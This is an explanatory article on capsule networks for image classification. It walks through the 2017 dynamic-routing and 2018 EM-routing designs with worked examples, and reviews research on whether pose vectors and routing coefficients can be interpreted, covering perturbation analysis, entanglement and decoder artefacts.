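# Interpreting capsule networks: what dynamic routing and pose vectors can explain

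## What is a capsule network, and why was it expected to explain itself?

A capsule network is an artificial neural network, applied mostly to images, that uses small groups of neurons, called capsules, in place of single neurons. Each capsule outputs a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of the one number an ordinary neuron outputs. Its designers hoped that this vector would describe one thing in the image, giving its presence, position, size and tilt. A procedure called routing recalculates for each image how strongly each capsule feeds each capsule in the layer above.

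Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) first proposed capsules in *Transforming autoencoders*, as a replacement for feature detectors that output a single number. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) turned the proposal into a complete image classifier in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* and published a revised version in 2018.

Capsule networks appealed partly because they promised transparency, whereas a trained network normally produces an answer without giving reasons. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Learning with Capsules*, suggest that networks would be easier to interpret if they broke images down into parts and wholes, as people do. Standard networks cannot build a different tree of parts and wholes for each image, and capsule networks were an attempt to do so. *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks* (2025) also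 attributes the hope for transparency to the hierarchy of learned concepts inside the network. If that hierarchy existed and people could read it, the network's intermediate results would explain its answer.

### What pooling discards

When capsules appeared, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network, which consists of layers of feature detectors. Each detector is a small grid of learned weights. The network slides it across the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the detector's pattern, such as a short diagonal edge. Because the weights are the same at every position, the network can detect a pattern learned in one part of the image anywhere else. Higher layers apply their own detectors to the results of lower ones and respond to corners, then loops, then perhaps noses.

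Between these layers many networks insert pooling. The commonest form, max-pooling, cuts each map of detector outputs into small regions and passes on only the highest value in each. Suppose the regions are two cells by two, and a nose detector outputs 0.9 in one cell and zero in the other three. The next layer receives 0.9 whichever cell it was. For naming the object this is convenient, because a small shift of the picture leaves the output alone. Mathematicians call the property invariance: for a shift $T$ and a feature mapping $f$,

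$$f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

Hinton thought this was a bad trade-off. The 2011 paper argued that after several rounds of such subsampling, the network retains only imprecise information about where its high-level features are. It can then no longer compute the exact spatial relation between a nose and a mouth, which is needed to recognise a particular face. *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously* (Hinton, 2013), a set of lecture slides, repeated the argument under the heading that convolutional networks are "doomed", although Hinton knew they were performing well at the time. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), a summary of a public question session, quotes him as saying of pooling that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster".

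A typical classifier may still label a portrait as a face after its eyes, nose and mouth have been shuffled, because all the parts are present somewhere in the image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call this failure the Picasso problem.

Capsules aim for a different property, equivariance, in which the output changes in step with the picture:

$$f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).$$

The $T$ on the right acts on the output. Convolution without pooling already behaves this way for shifts. If the digit moves three pixels, the pattern of detector outputs moves too. It does not behave this way for rotation or a change of viewpoint, and even for shifts, the position is recorded only by *which* detector responds (place-coding). In a capsule network, Sabour and colleagues wanted the numbers inside each vector to encode more of the position at each higher layer (rate-coding), so they gave higher capsules more dimensions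 than lower ones.

The numbers in the vector are supposed to help the network recognise wholes from their parts. When a head turns, the pixels change in complicated ways, but the nose keeps its place relative to the face. A network could store that relation once, as a matrix, and use it from every angle. It could then use the matrix to predict the position and tilt of the face from those of the nose, and a second matrix to predict them from the mouth. If the two predictions agree, there is probably a face; if they don't, the picture just contains a nose and a mouth. Predictions rarely agree in many dimensions by chance, so agreement is strong evidence of a face.

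### The 2017 network, step by step

Sabour and colleagues built their main network for MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network's first layer is an ordinary convolution with 256 detectors that each cover 9 by 9 pixels. It produces 256 maps of 20 by 20 numbers.

A second convolution turns these maps into the primary capsules, the lowest capsule layer. There are 32 types of primary capsule, each repeated on a 6 by 6 grid of positions, for a total of 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 capsules. Each capsule outputs a pose vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ of 8 numbers. There is no routing between the first layer and the primary capsules, because the first layer outputs single numbers, which have no directions that could agree.

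At the top are ten class capsules, one for each digit, with pose vectors of 16 numbers. Every primary capsule $i$ makes a prediction, or vote, for the pose of every class capsule $j$. The vote is its own pose multiplied by a learned matrix:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i.$$

Each matrix has 16 × 8 = 128 entries, and there are 11,520 matrices, one for each pair of capsules, so together they hold about 1.5 million weights. The whole network has 6.8 million weights, not counting its decoder, the small network described below that redraws the digit. Nearly all the weights outside these matrices, about 5.3 million, are in the convolution that produces the primary capsules. So ordinary convolution determines what the "parts" are. Sabour and colleagues say that this lowest step is a very different computation from assembling parts into wholes, which is what they designed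 capsules to do.

Routing decides how much each vote counts. Every pair of capsules has a running score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero for each new image. A softmax turns a lower capsule's ten scores into ten routing coefficients (the 2017 paper calls them coupling coefficients):

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the possible parents $k$. A lower capsule therefore has a fixed budget of 1 to divide among the parents above it, and begins by giving 0.1 to each of the ten. The total input to a class capsule is the sum of the votes it receives, weighted by these coefficients:

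$$\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}.$$

Next comes a "squashing" function, which keeps the direction of the vector and compresses its length to below 1:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}\;\frac{\mathbf{s}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert}.$$

Squashing shrinks an input vector of length 0.1 to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 0.5, and one of length 3 to 0.9. The resulting length, called the capsule activation, serves as the probability that the capsule's entity is present. The vector's direction represents everything else about the entity. The same squashing applies to the primary capsules.

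The last step compares each vote with the output it helped to produce. The measure of agreement is the scalar product of the two vectors, which is large when both are long and point the same way, and the procedure adds it to the score:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j.$$

Then the softmax, the weighted sum and the squashing run again with the new scores, in a loop called dynamic routing. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes. More passes tended to overfit the training images, and by the fifth the average score on MNIST changed by only about 0.00001. The matrices are fixed once training ends, but the coefficients are not stored. As *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) points out, the loop computes them at test time as well as in training.

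Training adjusts the matrices and the convolutions by means of a margin loss, computed separately for each class $k$:

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\, m^+ - \lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert)^2 + \lambda\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\, \lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert - m^-)^2,$$

with $m^+ = 0.9$, $m^- = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. $T_k$ is 1 if digit $k$ is in the image and 0 if it is not. The loss pushes the correct capsule's length above 0.9 and all the others below 0.1. The factor $\lambda$ halves the penalty for absent digits, which would otherwise shrink every capsule early in training. Because each class has its own term, the ten lengths need not add up to 1, and an image can contain two digits at once.

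Nothing in the margin loss says what the direction of a class capsule should encode. That is the job of the decoder, three fully connected layers trained along with the rest. During training the network sets nine of the ten class capsules to zero, keeps the correct one, and has the decoder redraw the image from those 16 numbers. With $x_p$ for the original brightness of pixel $p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ for the redrawn one, the full training objective is

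$$L = \sum_k L_k + 0.0005 \sum_p (x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2.$$

The small factor keeps the redrawing from dominating the classification. To redraw this particular 5, the decoder needs its thickness and slant, which it can get only from the pose vector.

Sabour and colleagues reported an error of 0.25% on MNIST, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the capsule network's error was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. They also trained both kinds of network on digits that had only been shifted, then tested them on digits with small random rotations, stretches and shears. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, although the two had scored almost the same on ordinary digits. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where seven capsule networks combined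 had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, since a capsule network works best when it can account for everything in the picture. Scaling has remained a problem. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network reached about 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the leading networks of other kinds reached about 90%.

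### Routing three votes by hand

As a small example of the loop, suppose three lower capsules, A, B and C, cast two-dimensional votes for two possible parents, J and K. The votes for J are (1, 0) from A, (1, 0) from B and (0, 1) from C. The votes for K, in the same order, are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). A's and B's votes are identical for J and opposite for K.

All scores start at zero, so with two parents every coefficient is 0.5. The input to J is half the sum of its votes, (1, 0.5), with squared length 1.25. Squashing gives an output of about (0.497, 0.248), with length 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.556. At K the votes of A and B cancel, leaving an input of (0, 0.5), which squashing reduces to (0, 0.2).

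Now the agreements. A's vote for J, (1, 0), has a scalar product of 0.497 with J's output, while its vote for K has a scalar product of 0 with K's. A's scores become 0.497 and 0, and the softmax gives J a share of

$$\frac{e^{0.497}}{e^{0.497}+e^{0}} = 0.622.$$

B's vote for K points the other way, but its scalar product with K's output is also 0, so B gets the same 0.622. C's agreement is 0.248 with J and 0.2 with K, so its share for J rises only to 0.512. With these new coefficients, J's output grows to 0.644 and K's falls to 0.192. A third pass, the last under the recommended setting, continues in the same direction.

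| Pass | A's and B's share to J | C's share to J | Length of J | Length of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.512 | 0.644 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.749 | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.184 |

If J were the correct class, the margin loss after the third pass would be (0.9 − 0.716)² = 0.034 for J and 0.5 × (0.184 − 0.1)² = 0.004 for K. Training would then change the matrices to lengthen J further.

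C's vote for J is at right angles to the votes of A and B, so it supports neither of them, yet C's share for J slowly rises. This happens because C's vote is part of J's output. The second component of that output comes from C alone, so C's vote is partly being compared with its own contribution. The same happens at K, whose whole output is C's vote. A coefficient near one half can therefore belong to a capsule that fits neither parent particularly well.

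### EM routing

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) replaced most of this machinery. Each capsule now has a 4 by 4 pose matrix and a separate activation $a$ between 0 and 1, so length no longer has to represent presence. A vote is the product of the lower capsule's pose matrix and a learned 4 by 4 matrix, $\mathbf{V}_{ij} = \mathbf{M}_i\mathbf{W}_{ij}$. This design comes from computer graphics, where 4 by 4 matrices represent rotation, shift and scaling. If a change of viewpoint multiplies every part's pose by the same matrix $\mathbf{T}$, every vote becomes $\mathbf{T}\mathbf{M}_i\mathbf{W}_{ij}$, so votes that agreed before still agree.

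Routing becomes a search for clusters. The procedure treats each higher capsule as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud in the space of possible poses, and fits it to the votes with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method that alternates two steps. At the start every lower capsule spreads its coefficients $R_{ij}$ evenly over the parents. The M-step multiplies them by the lower capsules' activations and then computes, for each dimension $h$ of the vote, the weighted mean $\mu_j^h$ and variance $(\sigma_j^h)^2$ of the votes that parent $j$ receives. The mean becomes the parent's pose. The spread determines its activation:

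$$a_j = \text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a - \sum_h(\beta_u + \log\sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij}\big)\Big),$$

where training sets $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the one in the margin loss) rises on a fixed schedule. A tight cluster has a small $\sigma$, hence a low cost and a high activation. The E-step then recomputes the coefficients. With $p_j$ for the density of capsule $i$'s vote under parent $j$'s Gaussian,

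$$R_{ij} = \frac{a_j\,p_j}{\sum_k a_k\,p_k}.$$

If A, B and C above are all fully active, applying the M-step to their votes gives a variance in the first dimension of 0.22 at J and 0.67 at K. The variance in the second dimension is the same for both. K loses here because its votes are scattered, whereas in the 2017 procedure it lost because they cancelled.

Hinton and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. First, squashing is an arbitrary function, and it prevents the routing loop from minimising any sensible quantity. Second, the 2017 measure of agreement depends on a cosine, which flattens out near 1 and so barely separates a good match from an excellent one. Third, transforming a matrix of 16 numbers takes only 16 weights, while transforming a vector of 16 takes 256. On smallNORB, a set of grey photographs of toys taken from many angles, the new network's error was 1.8%, against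 2.7% for the 2017 design. In both versions, parents compete for each child's vote. In the attention mechanism of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, children instead compete for each parent's attention.

### What the design promised

Someone who wants to read such a network is relying on three promises, and researchers have since put each of them to the test.

Each capsule should represent one entity, and the 2017 abstract says its vector describes "a specific type of entity such as an object or an object part". For class capsules, the labels enforce this because the margin loss ties one capsule to the digit 7 and another to the digit 8. For primary capsules, no term in the loss specifies parts such as strokes or loops, and the designers relied on training to produce them. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, if the design succeeds, rotating or moving the object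 should change the direction of the capsule's vector but not its length. The design also relies on the strong assumption that each location in the image contains at most one instance of the type of entity a capsule represents, so two overlapping 3s would have to share a single capsule.

Each dimension of a pose vector was expected to have a readable meaning, such as the thickness of a stroke. Sabour and colleagues offered some early evidence by changing one number at a time and having the decoder redraw the digit, but the formulas do not require it. If we rotate the axes of one class capsule's 16-dimensional space and change its matrices to match, every length and scalar product stays the same, so routing proceeds exactly as before, and the decoder's first layer can be adjusted to undo the rotation. The loss is identical, but each of the 16 numbers now represents a mixture of what the old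 ones represented. Any readable single dimensions must therefore be a by-product of training. Similarly, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that nothing constrains the 4 by 4 matrices of EM routing to be the interpretable geometric transformations that inspired them.

Finally, the routing coefficients should form a parse tree. In grammar, a parse tree shows how words join into phrases and phrases into a sentence. Here the nodes are active capsules, and a strong coefficient marks the link from a part to its whole. Sabour and colleagues compare this to carving a sculpture from a rock. The network is fixed, and for each image routing selects a different tree within it by assigning each active capsule one parent.

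The softmax gives every parent some weight rather than choosing one, and Mitterreiter and colleagues describe the resulting edges as fuzzy. With ten parents and three passes, a vote of length 1 that agrees almost perfectly with one parent and is neutral towards the other nine gets a coefficient of at most $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or about 0.45. Training can concentrate more of the weight on one parent by making votes longer. The MNIST network also has only two layers of capsules, so its tree has a single level of branches, connecting small image fragments directly to whole digits. Mitterreiter and colleagues built deeper networks in which a proper hierarchy could emerge, and concluded that none did.

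A promise that a network will explain itself could refer to either of two tasks, which much of the literature conflates. *FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023), a framework for methods that examine the internals of convolutional networks, separates them into interpretation and explanation. Interpretation means identifying which features of its training data a model encodes internally, and which of those matter for its functioning. An example is finding that some dimension of the class capsule for 6 controls the size of the loop. Explanation means identifying which characteristics of a specific input led the model to its output, such as finding that the network classified one handwritten digit as a 6 because of the loop at its lower left.

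It is possible to have interpretation without explanation, or the reverse. A capsule might respond reliably to loops across the whole dataset yet have no effect on the answer for a given image. Conversely, a list of the capsules that decided one answer is little use to a reader who does not know what they represent. A readable pose vector would mainly help with interpretation. Routing coefficients offered a possible route to explanation, since the network computes them anew for each image. A trustworthy parse tree would have helped with both. Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo (2026), in *A taxonomy of interpretation and explanation methods for capsule network architectures*, applied the same distinction to the capsule literature and found that most of the work had gone into interpretation, with explanation still relatively unexplored.

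## What do the numbers in a pose vector stand for?

Training attaches no labels to the 16 numbers in a class capsule's pose vector, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one controls. The standard method uses the decoder. It starts by running an image through the network and taking the pose vector $\mathbf{v}$ of the winning class capsule. The researcher then adds a small amount $\delta$ to one number, leaves the other fifteen alone, and has the decoder draw the result:

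$$\hat{x}(d,\delta) = D(\mathbf{v} + \delta\,\mathbf{e}_d).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, and $\mathbf{e}_d$ is a vector with 1 in position $d$ and 0 everywhere else. A series of values of $\delta$ gives a row of drawings whose pose vectors differ only in dimension $d$. If the strokes get thicker along the row and nothing else changes, dimension $d$ presumably controls thickness. This method is usually called perturbation analysis.

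Sabour and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2017, expected readable results because the decoder has only the correct digit's vector to work from, so the numbers in it have to cover the different ways people write that digit. They moved each number from −0.25 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05, which gives eleven drawings per dimension. One of the 16 dimensions almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others changed stroke thickness or slant, and some affected only one part of the digit, such as the length of the tail of a 2. In the capsule for 6, one dimension set the length of the upward stroke and another set the size of the loop.

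Sabour and colleagues published six rows of drawings, one per dimension, out of a possible 160 for ten capsules with 16 dimensions each. They labelled the rows "scale and thickness", "stroke thickness", "localized skew", "width and translation" and, twice, "localized part". Two of these labels name two properties, and Sabour and colleagues acknowledged that some dimensions represent combinations. Zhang and Zhu (2018) repeated the labels without that qualification in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, an early survey of methods for interpreting neural networks.

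The pose matrices of EM routing produce similar drawings. For *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, Bondarenko, Tawalbeh and Oramas trained an EM routing network on MNIST. Adding a decoder lowered its accuracy from 98% to 97%. For one image of each digit, they varied each of the 16 matrix entries from −0.3 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05. Some entries changed the whole digit and others changed a single stroke. One entry bent the top stroke of a 7, another lengthened the bottom curve of a 5, and a third opened or closed the top of a 4.

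These drawings led Bondarenko and colleagues to doubt the word "pose". Hinton and colleagues had tested their pose matrices on photographs of toys taken from many angles, which suggests that the matrix holds an object's position and orientation in space. But whether the top of a 4 is open depends on handwriting rather than position or orientation. Bondarenko and colleagues concluded that the content of the matrix depends heavily on the dataset, and they prefer the older term "instantiation parameters", which covers any property that varies between examples of a class.

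### How far to move a number

A change of 0.25 is large relative to the numbers in a pose vector. If a vector of length 0.9 spreads evenly over 16 dimensions, each number has a size of 0.9/√16 = 0.225. Adding 0.25 to 0.225 more than doubles it, and subtracting 0.25 makes it negative.

The change also affects the vector's length, which serves as the probability that the digit is present. In this example the length rises from 0.90 to 0.99 in one direction and falls to 0.87 in the other. If the number being changed starts at a larger value, say 0.5, adding 0.25 gives a vector of length 1.06, which squashing can never produce. The decoder then produces an image from an input unlike any it received in training.

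Papers vary the numbers in a pose vector over very different ranges. *PointCaps* (2021), which applies capsules to three-dimensional shapes made of points, varied one dimension of a lamp's vector between −5 and 5 and found that this compressed the lamp along one axis. In a network with the 2017 squashing function, every number stays between −1 and 1.

In *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (2023; journal version 2025), Tawalbeh and Oramas measured the ranges of capsule output values instead of relying on custom. They trained the 2017 network and an EM-routing network on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. They then ran each class's examples through the trained networks and recorded the lowest and highest values in the class capsule's output. The table gives some of the ranges for the 2017 network.

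| Class | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 to 0.30 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.20 to 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.28 |
| 5 | −0.55 to 0.50 | −0.30 to 0.30 |
| 6 | −0.10 to 0.47 | −0.50 to 0.57 |
| 8 | −0.45 to 0.22 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| Widest over all ten classes | −0.55 to 0.50 | −0.60 to 0.60 |

The customary range is 0.5 wide, less than half as wide as the widest range on either dataset. Under EM routing, the values ran from about 0.1 to 1 for every digit, so most values in a range centred on zero never occur.

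For their own test, Tawalbeh and Oramas divided the widest range over all ten classes into 12 values. They set each dimension to each value in turn, replacing the original number instead of adding to it. The difference was clearest in two more recent capsule designs. The drawings from these networks barely changed with the customary range, but with the measured range the 1 and the 6 rotated and the 9 changed shape. A researcher who had used only the customary range could have concluded that these dimensions did nothing.

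The wider range has the opposite weakness. On MNIST, no number in the capsule for 6 fell below −0.1, but the common range starts at −0.55, so some of the drawings of a 6 come from vectors the network never produced. A dimension that hardly varies also gets the same range as one that varies a lot. Tawalbeh and Oramas partly addressed this by repeating the test with each class's own range.

They also fed the altered drawings back into each network to see how often it still classified them correctly. In the 2017 network, accuracy stayed fairly high, which suggests that most of the changes affected the digit's style but not its identity. In the EM-routing network, accuracy fell gradually as the values approached the top of the range.

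### One number, several properties

In a disentangled pose vector, each number would control only one property, but Tawalbeh and Oramas found that changing one dimension altered both the rotation and the thickness in their drawings of the digits 1 to 4. When they used ranges specific to each class, properties again changed together, rotation with thickness in some cases and brightness with shape in others. The EM-routing network behaved similarly. Tawalbeh and Oramas concluded that capsule networks might be interpretable but that their representations are not disentangled. They judged this from the drawings, without measuring thickness or angle, so the study shows that properties mix but not how strongly.

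Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, had already seen mixing in a smaller network whose class capsules had two numbers each. When they varied each number between −0.25 and 0.25 in steps of 0.1, the thickness and shape of the digits changed together. Mixing is hard to avoid with two numbers, because handwriting varies in thickness, slant, width and other properties, and the same two numbers must also signal that the digit is present. The 16-dimensional result is more informative because those capsules had enough numbers to represent the properties separately.

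Mixed numbers can still hold precise information. Suppose $t$ and $s$ are a digit's thickness and slant, measured as deviations from the average, and a capsule stores them as

$$v_1 = \frac{t+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{t-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Raising $v_1$ by 0.2 raises both thickness and slant by 0.141, so a row of drawings would show the two changing together. Raising $v_1$ and $v_2$ by 0.141 each raises thickness by 0.2 and leaves slant unchanged. The capsule encodes both properties exactly, but neither number corresponds to a single property, so a test that changes one number at a time cannot isolate thickness.

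We should expect such mixtures, given the rotation argument in the previous section. Hu and Liu (2022), in *β-CapsNet*, suspect that capsules are entangled because nothing in training constrains them, and propose an extra penalty to separate the dimensions. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) acknowledges that the original capsule researchers' designs from 2017 to 2019 left disentangled encodings of position to later work.

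### The same number in different digits

Tawalbeh and Oramas also noticed that a given dimension could control different properties in different classes. The wiring of the 2017 decoder explains why. The decoder has 160 inputs, 16 for each class capsule, and all but 16 of them are zero at any time. If $\mathbf{A}_k$ is the block of first-layer weights attached to class $k$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, then the first layer computes

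$$\mathbf{h} = \max(0,\ \mathbf{A}_k\mathbf{v}_k + \mathbf{b}).$$

The digits 2 and 7 use separate blocks, so the fifth number of one and the fifth number of the other have nothing in common except their place in the list. A complete key to the MNIST network would need 160 entries, 16 for each digit.

Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues (2019) changed the decoder for this reason in *DeepCaps*. Their decoder receives only the chosen capsule's numbers and no information about which capsule they came from, so all classes share one block $\mathbf{A}$. They state that this guarantees that each dimension represents the same property in every class.

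Sharing the block removes one source of disagreement between digits, but it doesn't guarantee that a number means the same thing for all of them. With separate blocks, training can rotate the axes of the capsule for 7 on its own without increasing the loss, whereas with a shared block it can only do so by rotating all the capsules together. The common axes can still mix several properties. And since the decoder no longer receives the class separately, the numbers have to encode which digit to draw as well as its style. A decoder with several layers could treat the same number as thickness where the other numbers indicate a 7, and as slant where they indicate a 2.

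### Drawing the classes that lost

The decoder can also help explain a mistake. After training, a researcher can decode the vector of any class into a drawing, even if that class is wrong. When a network classified a 5 as a 3, Sabour and colleagues decoded the vectors for both classes and interpreted the two drawings as showing how the network had confused the digits.

Shahroudnejad and colleagues applied the same idea to every misclassified digit among 1,000 test images. The correct class had the second-longest vector in every case but one, where it had the third-longest. The original image looked similar to the drawings from both the predicted class and the correct one. Because the lengths usually dropped sharply after third place, the researchers suggested offering the second and third classes to the user as alternatives. Any classifier that scores every class can supply such a ranking,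 so the capsule network adds only the drawings.

Their other explanation of the errors is weaker. They plotted the two numbers of the winning capsule for all the test digits and saw overlap between the points for 1 and 7, 6 and 9, and 3 and 5. They inferred that the network was likely to mix up these pairs. But each class's numbers come from a different capsule, with its own matrices and decoder weights. Rotating the axes of one capsule would move its points to another part of the plot without changing any predictions. Some overlap is also inevitable because most winning vectors have lengths between 0.9 and 1, which puts all ten classes in the same narrow ring.

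Quetscher, Kaufmann and Frochte extended the method to letters in *Investigation of Capsule Networks Regarding their Potential of Explainability and Image Rankings* (2022). They trained a network of the 2017 type on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters with 26 classes and 800 test images for each. For one image of a B, the vector from the H capsule had a length of 0.59 and the vector from the B capsule only 0.46. The two drawings suggested that this happened because the image could be either a lower-case b with part of the bottom missing or an h. In their published ranking of B images, the drawing of the rival letter was always recognisable when its vector was longer than 0.80, but only sometimes when it was shorter.

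They then counted the strongest wrong class for every test image. It was L for 622 of the 800 images of I, and I for 599 of the 800 images of L. G and Q were the next most frequent pair, at 275 and 349. People have trouble with the same letters, which gives some support to Quetscher and colleagues' claim that the network relies on features comparable to those people use, though similar mistakes can have different causes.

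Quetscher and colleagues got their most direct evidence by editing the input. They gradually changed a handwritten R into a K and ran all eleven versions through the network. Most of the change in output came between the sixth and seventh versions, when the length of the vector for R fell from 0.91 to 0.32 and the length for K rose from 0.48 to 0.91. They attributed the switch to the top line of the letter and to how firmly the loop of the R was connected. These lengths do not depend on the decoder's drawings, so the experiment tests which strokes affect the network's answer. However, it covers only one pair of letters, and each step may have changed more than one feature.

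### How much of the drawing comes from the decoder

In the MNIST network, the decoder has about 1.4 million weights and is trained to draw plausible digits, so some of what appears in a drawing may reflect what digits usually look like rather than what this particular vector contains. Quetscher and colleagues saw signs of this when broken lines and extra serifs in the originals mostly disappeared from the drawings, and strokes missing from the originals sometimes appeared. They suspected that the network was filling gaps to produce something closer to a generalised letter. When a missing stroke appears, we cannot tell from the drawing whether the capsule encoded it or the decoder supplied it. A capsule may also encode a detail that the decoder fails to draw.

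Zhang and Zhu gave a general form of this warning in their 2018 survey. They noted that when a network learns to turn a convolutional network's internal signals back into images, there is no mathematical guarantee that the images reflect what the original network represents.

Quetscher and colleagues consider their explanations trustworthy because the prediction and the drawing come from the same vector. Using a standard index of structural similarity, they found that drawings made from longer vectors tended to resemble their originals more closely. The correlation between vector length and similarity ranged from 0.53 for the letter I to 0.91 for V. In their view, a longer vector stores more features.

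The correlation could also have other causes. The margin loss lengthens the vector of the correct class, so the decoder receives mostly long vectors during training and may decode short ones poorly. An oddly written letter could also cause both a short vector and a poor drawing.

Drawings of rival classes must be interpreted with particular care, because the decoder never receives the vector of a wrong class in training. The weights attached to H are trained only on real examples of H. Given the H vector of a badly written b, the decoder draws an H in the style that those 16 numbers specify. The drawing does not show which strokes of the b made the H vector long, and Quetscher and colleagues acknowledge that areas of the drawing do not correspond directly to areas of the input.

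Sabour and colleagues ran a useful control on images of two overlapping digits. From a picture of a 5 and a 0, they decoded the capsule for 7, a digit that was neither in the image nor among the network's predictions, and no 7 appeared. In a picture of an 8 and a 1, the loop of the 8 likewise did not produce a 0. They concluded that the network does not just find the best fit for every digit, including those that are absent. The decoder therefore does not draw a convincing digit from just any vector. But the capsule of an absent digit should have a very short vector, and Quetscher and colleagues found that short vectors give faint drawings, so the control does not measure how much the decoder adds when the vector is long.

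In all the MNIST perturbation studies described here, the researchers named each row of drawings by judging the changes by eye. If a digit thickens and leans slightly, they may label the row "stroke thickness" because they notice the thickening first. A stricter test would measure the thickness, slant and width of each drawing and record how much each property changes per unit of each dimension. In a disentangled capsule, each dimension would strongly affect one property and barely affect the others.

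Many capsule networks cannot be tested this way because they have no decoder. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* notes that designers often leave it out because it improves performance mainly on simple datasets. The best-known evidence for readable pose vectors therefore comes from small pictures of digits and letters.

### Testing capsules without the decoder's drawings

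In *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020) objected that the 2017 test examined the decoder more than the capsules, and they tried two methods in which the decoder generates no images.

One method, activation maximisation, searches for the image that excites a class capsule most. An optimiser adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big),$$

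where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen class and $R(x)$ penalises unnatural images. In practice, Punjabi and colleagues kept the pixel values between 0 and 1 and smoothed the image after every 100 steps. They made 100 such images per network for the digit 6, using a capsule network trained with a decoder, a capsule network trained without one, and a convolutional network.

The capsule network's images all had the closed loop and curved upper stroke of a 6, while the convolutional network's had only vague oblong shapes in the lower half. For the digit 1, the capsule network produced recognisable 1s with a few artefacts, and the convolutional network produced little more than vertical lines. Punjabi and colleagues inferred that capsules capture more of what makes up a digit.

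The capsule network without a decoder complicates that conclusion, since noise obscured most of its images. The clear 6s therefore owed a good deal to the reconstruction term in the training objective, which the convolutional network lacked. Punjabi and colleagues left for later work whether the convolutional network would produce equally clear images with such a term. An image that excites a capsule as much as possible also differs from an ordinary one. It may contain a complete loop even if half a loop would be enough for the network to classify the image as a 6.

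The other method looks for directions in the pose space instead of single dimensions. Punjabi and colleagues took one digit and made a series of altered copies, for example scaled up and down by as much as 40% or rotated by up to 45 degrees either way. They passed the copies through the network and applied principal component analysis to the resulting capsule vectors. This standard technique finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A step along the second component $\mathbf{p}_2$ changes the vector to

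$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} + \tau\,\mathbf{p}_2,$$

which may alter all 16 numbers at once. Instead of decoding $\mathbf{v}'$, they searched for an input image that would make the network produce it.

For scale, vertical shift and thickness, the images they found changed in the intended way, with some distortion. Rotation worked less well, perhaps because the training digits varied little in rotation. Only parts of a 2 turned, and different parts turned in each direction. Moving along the first component mostly made the digit lose its shape. Punjabi and colleagues suggested that this component might be tied to the vector's length, and so to the digit's class, while the others carried style.

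This is better evidence than a row of decoded drawings that the capsules themselves encode such properties. It also fits the entanglement findings, because the properties followed combinations of numbers. Punjabi and colleagues remark that single values may not control single properties, although the 2017 work had claimed that they do. But they computed each set of components from copies of one image, so the experiment does not establish that the same direction means "thicker" for every 2, let alone for every digit.

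Punjabi and colleagues also measured how the variation in the capsule vectors is divided among the principal components. With routing and a strong reconstruction term, the variation was spread over many components. As they weakened the reconstruction term, it became concentrated in one or two. So in a capsule network trained without a decoder, most of the 16 dimensions may carry little information about the image.

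More recent work has tested whether the representation as a whole contains pose information. *EquiCaps* (2025) trains a capsule network on images of three-dimensional objects without class labels, and then retrieves the three images whose representations are closest to that of a given image. The retrieved images consistently showed objects in similar poses. Two other methods designed to preserve pose did equally well, and most of the remaining methods retrieved some similar poses, but less accurately. *EquiCaps* also illustrates pose vectors that change predictably when the object undergoes a known transformation, but neither result shows what any single number stands for.

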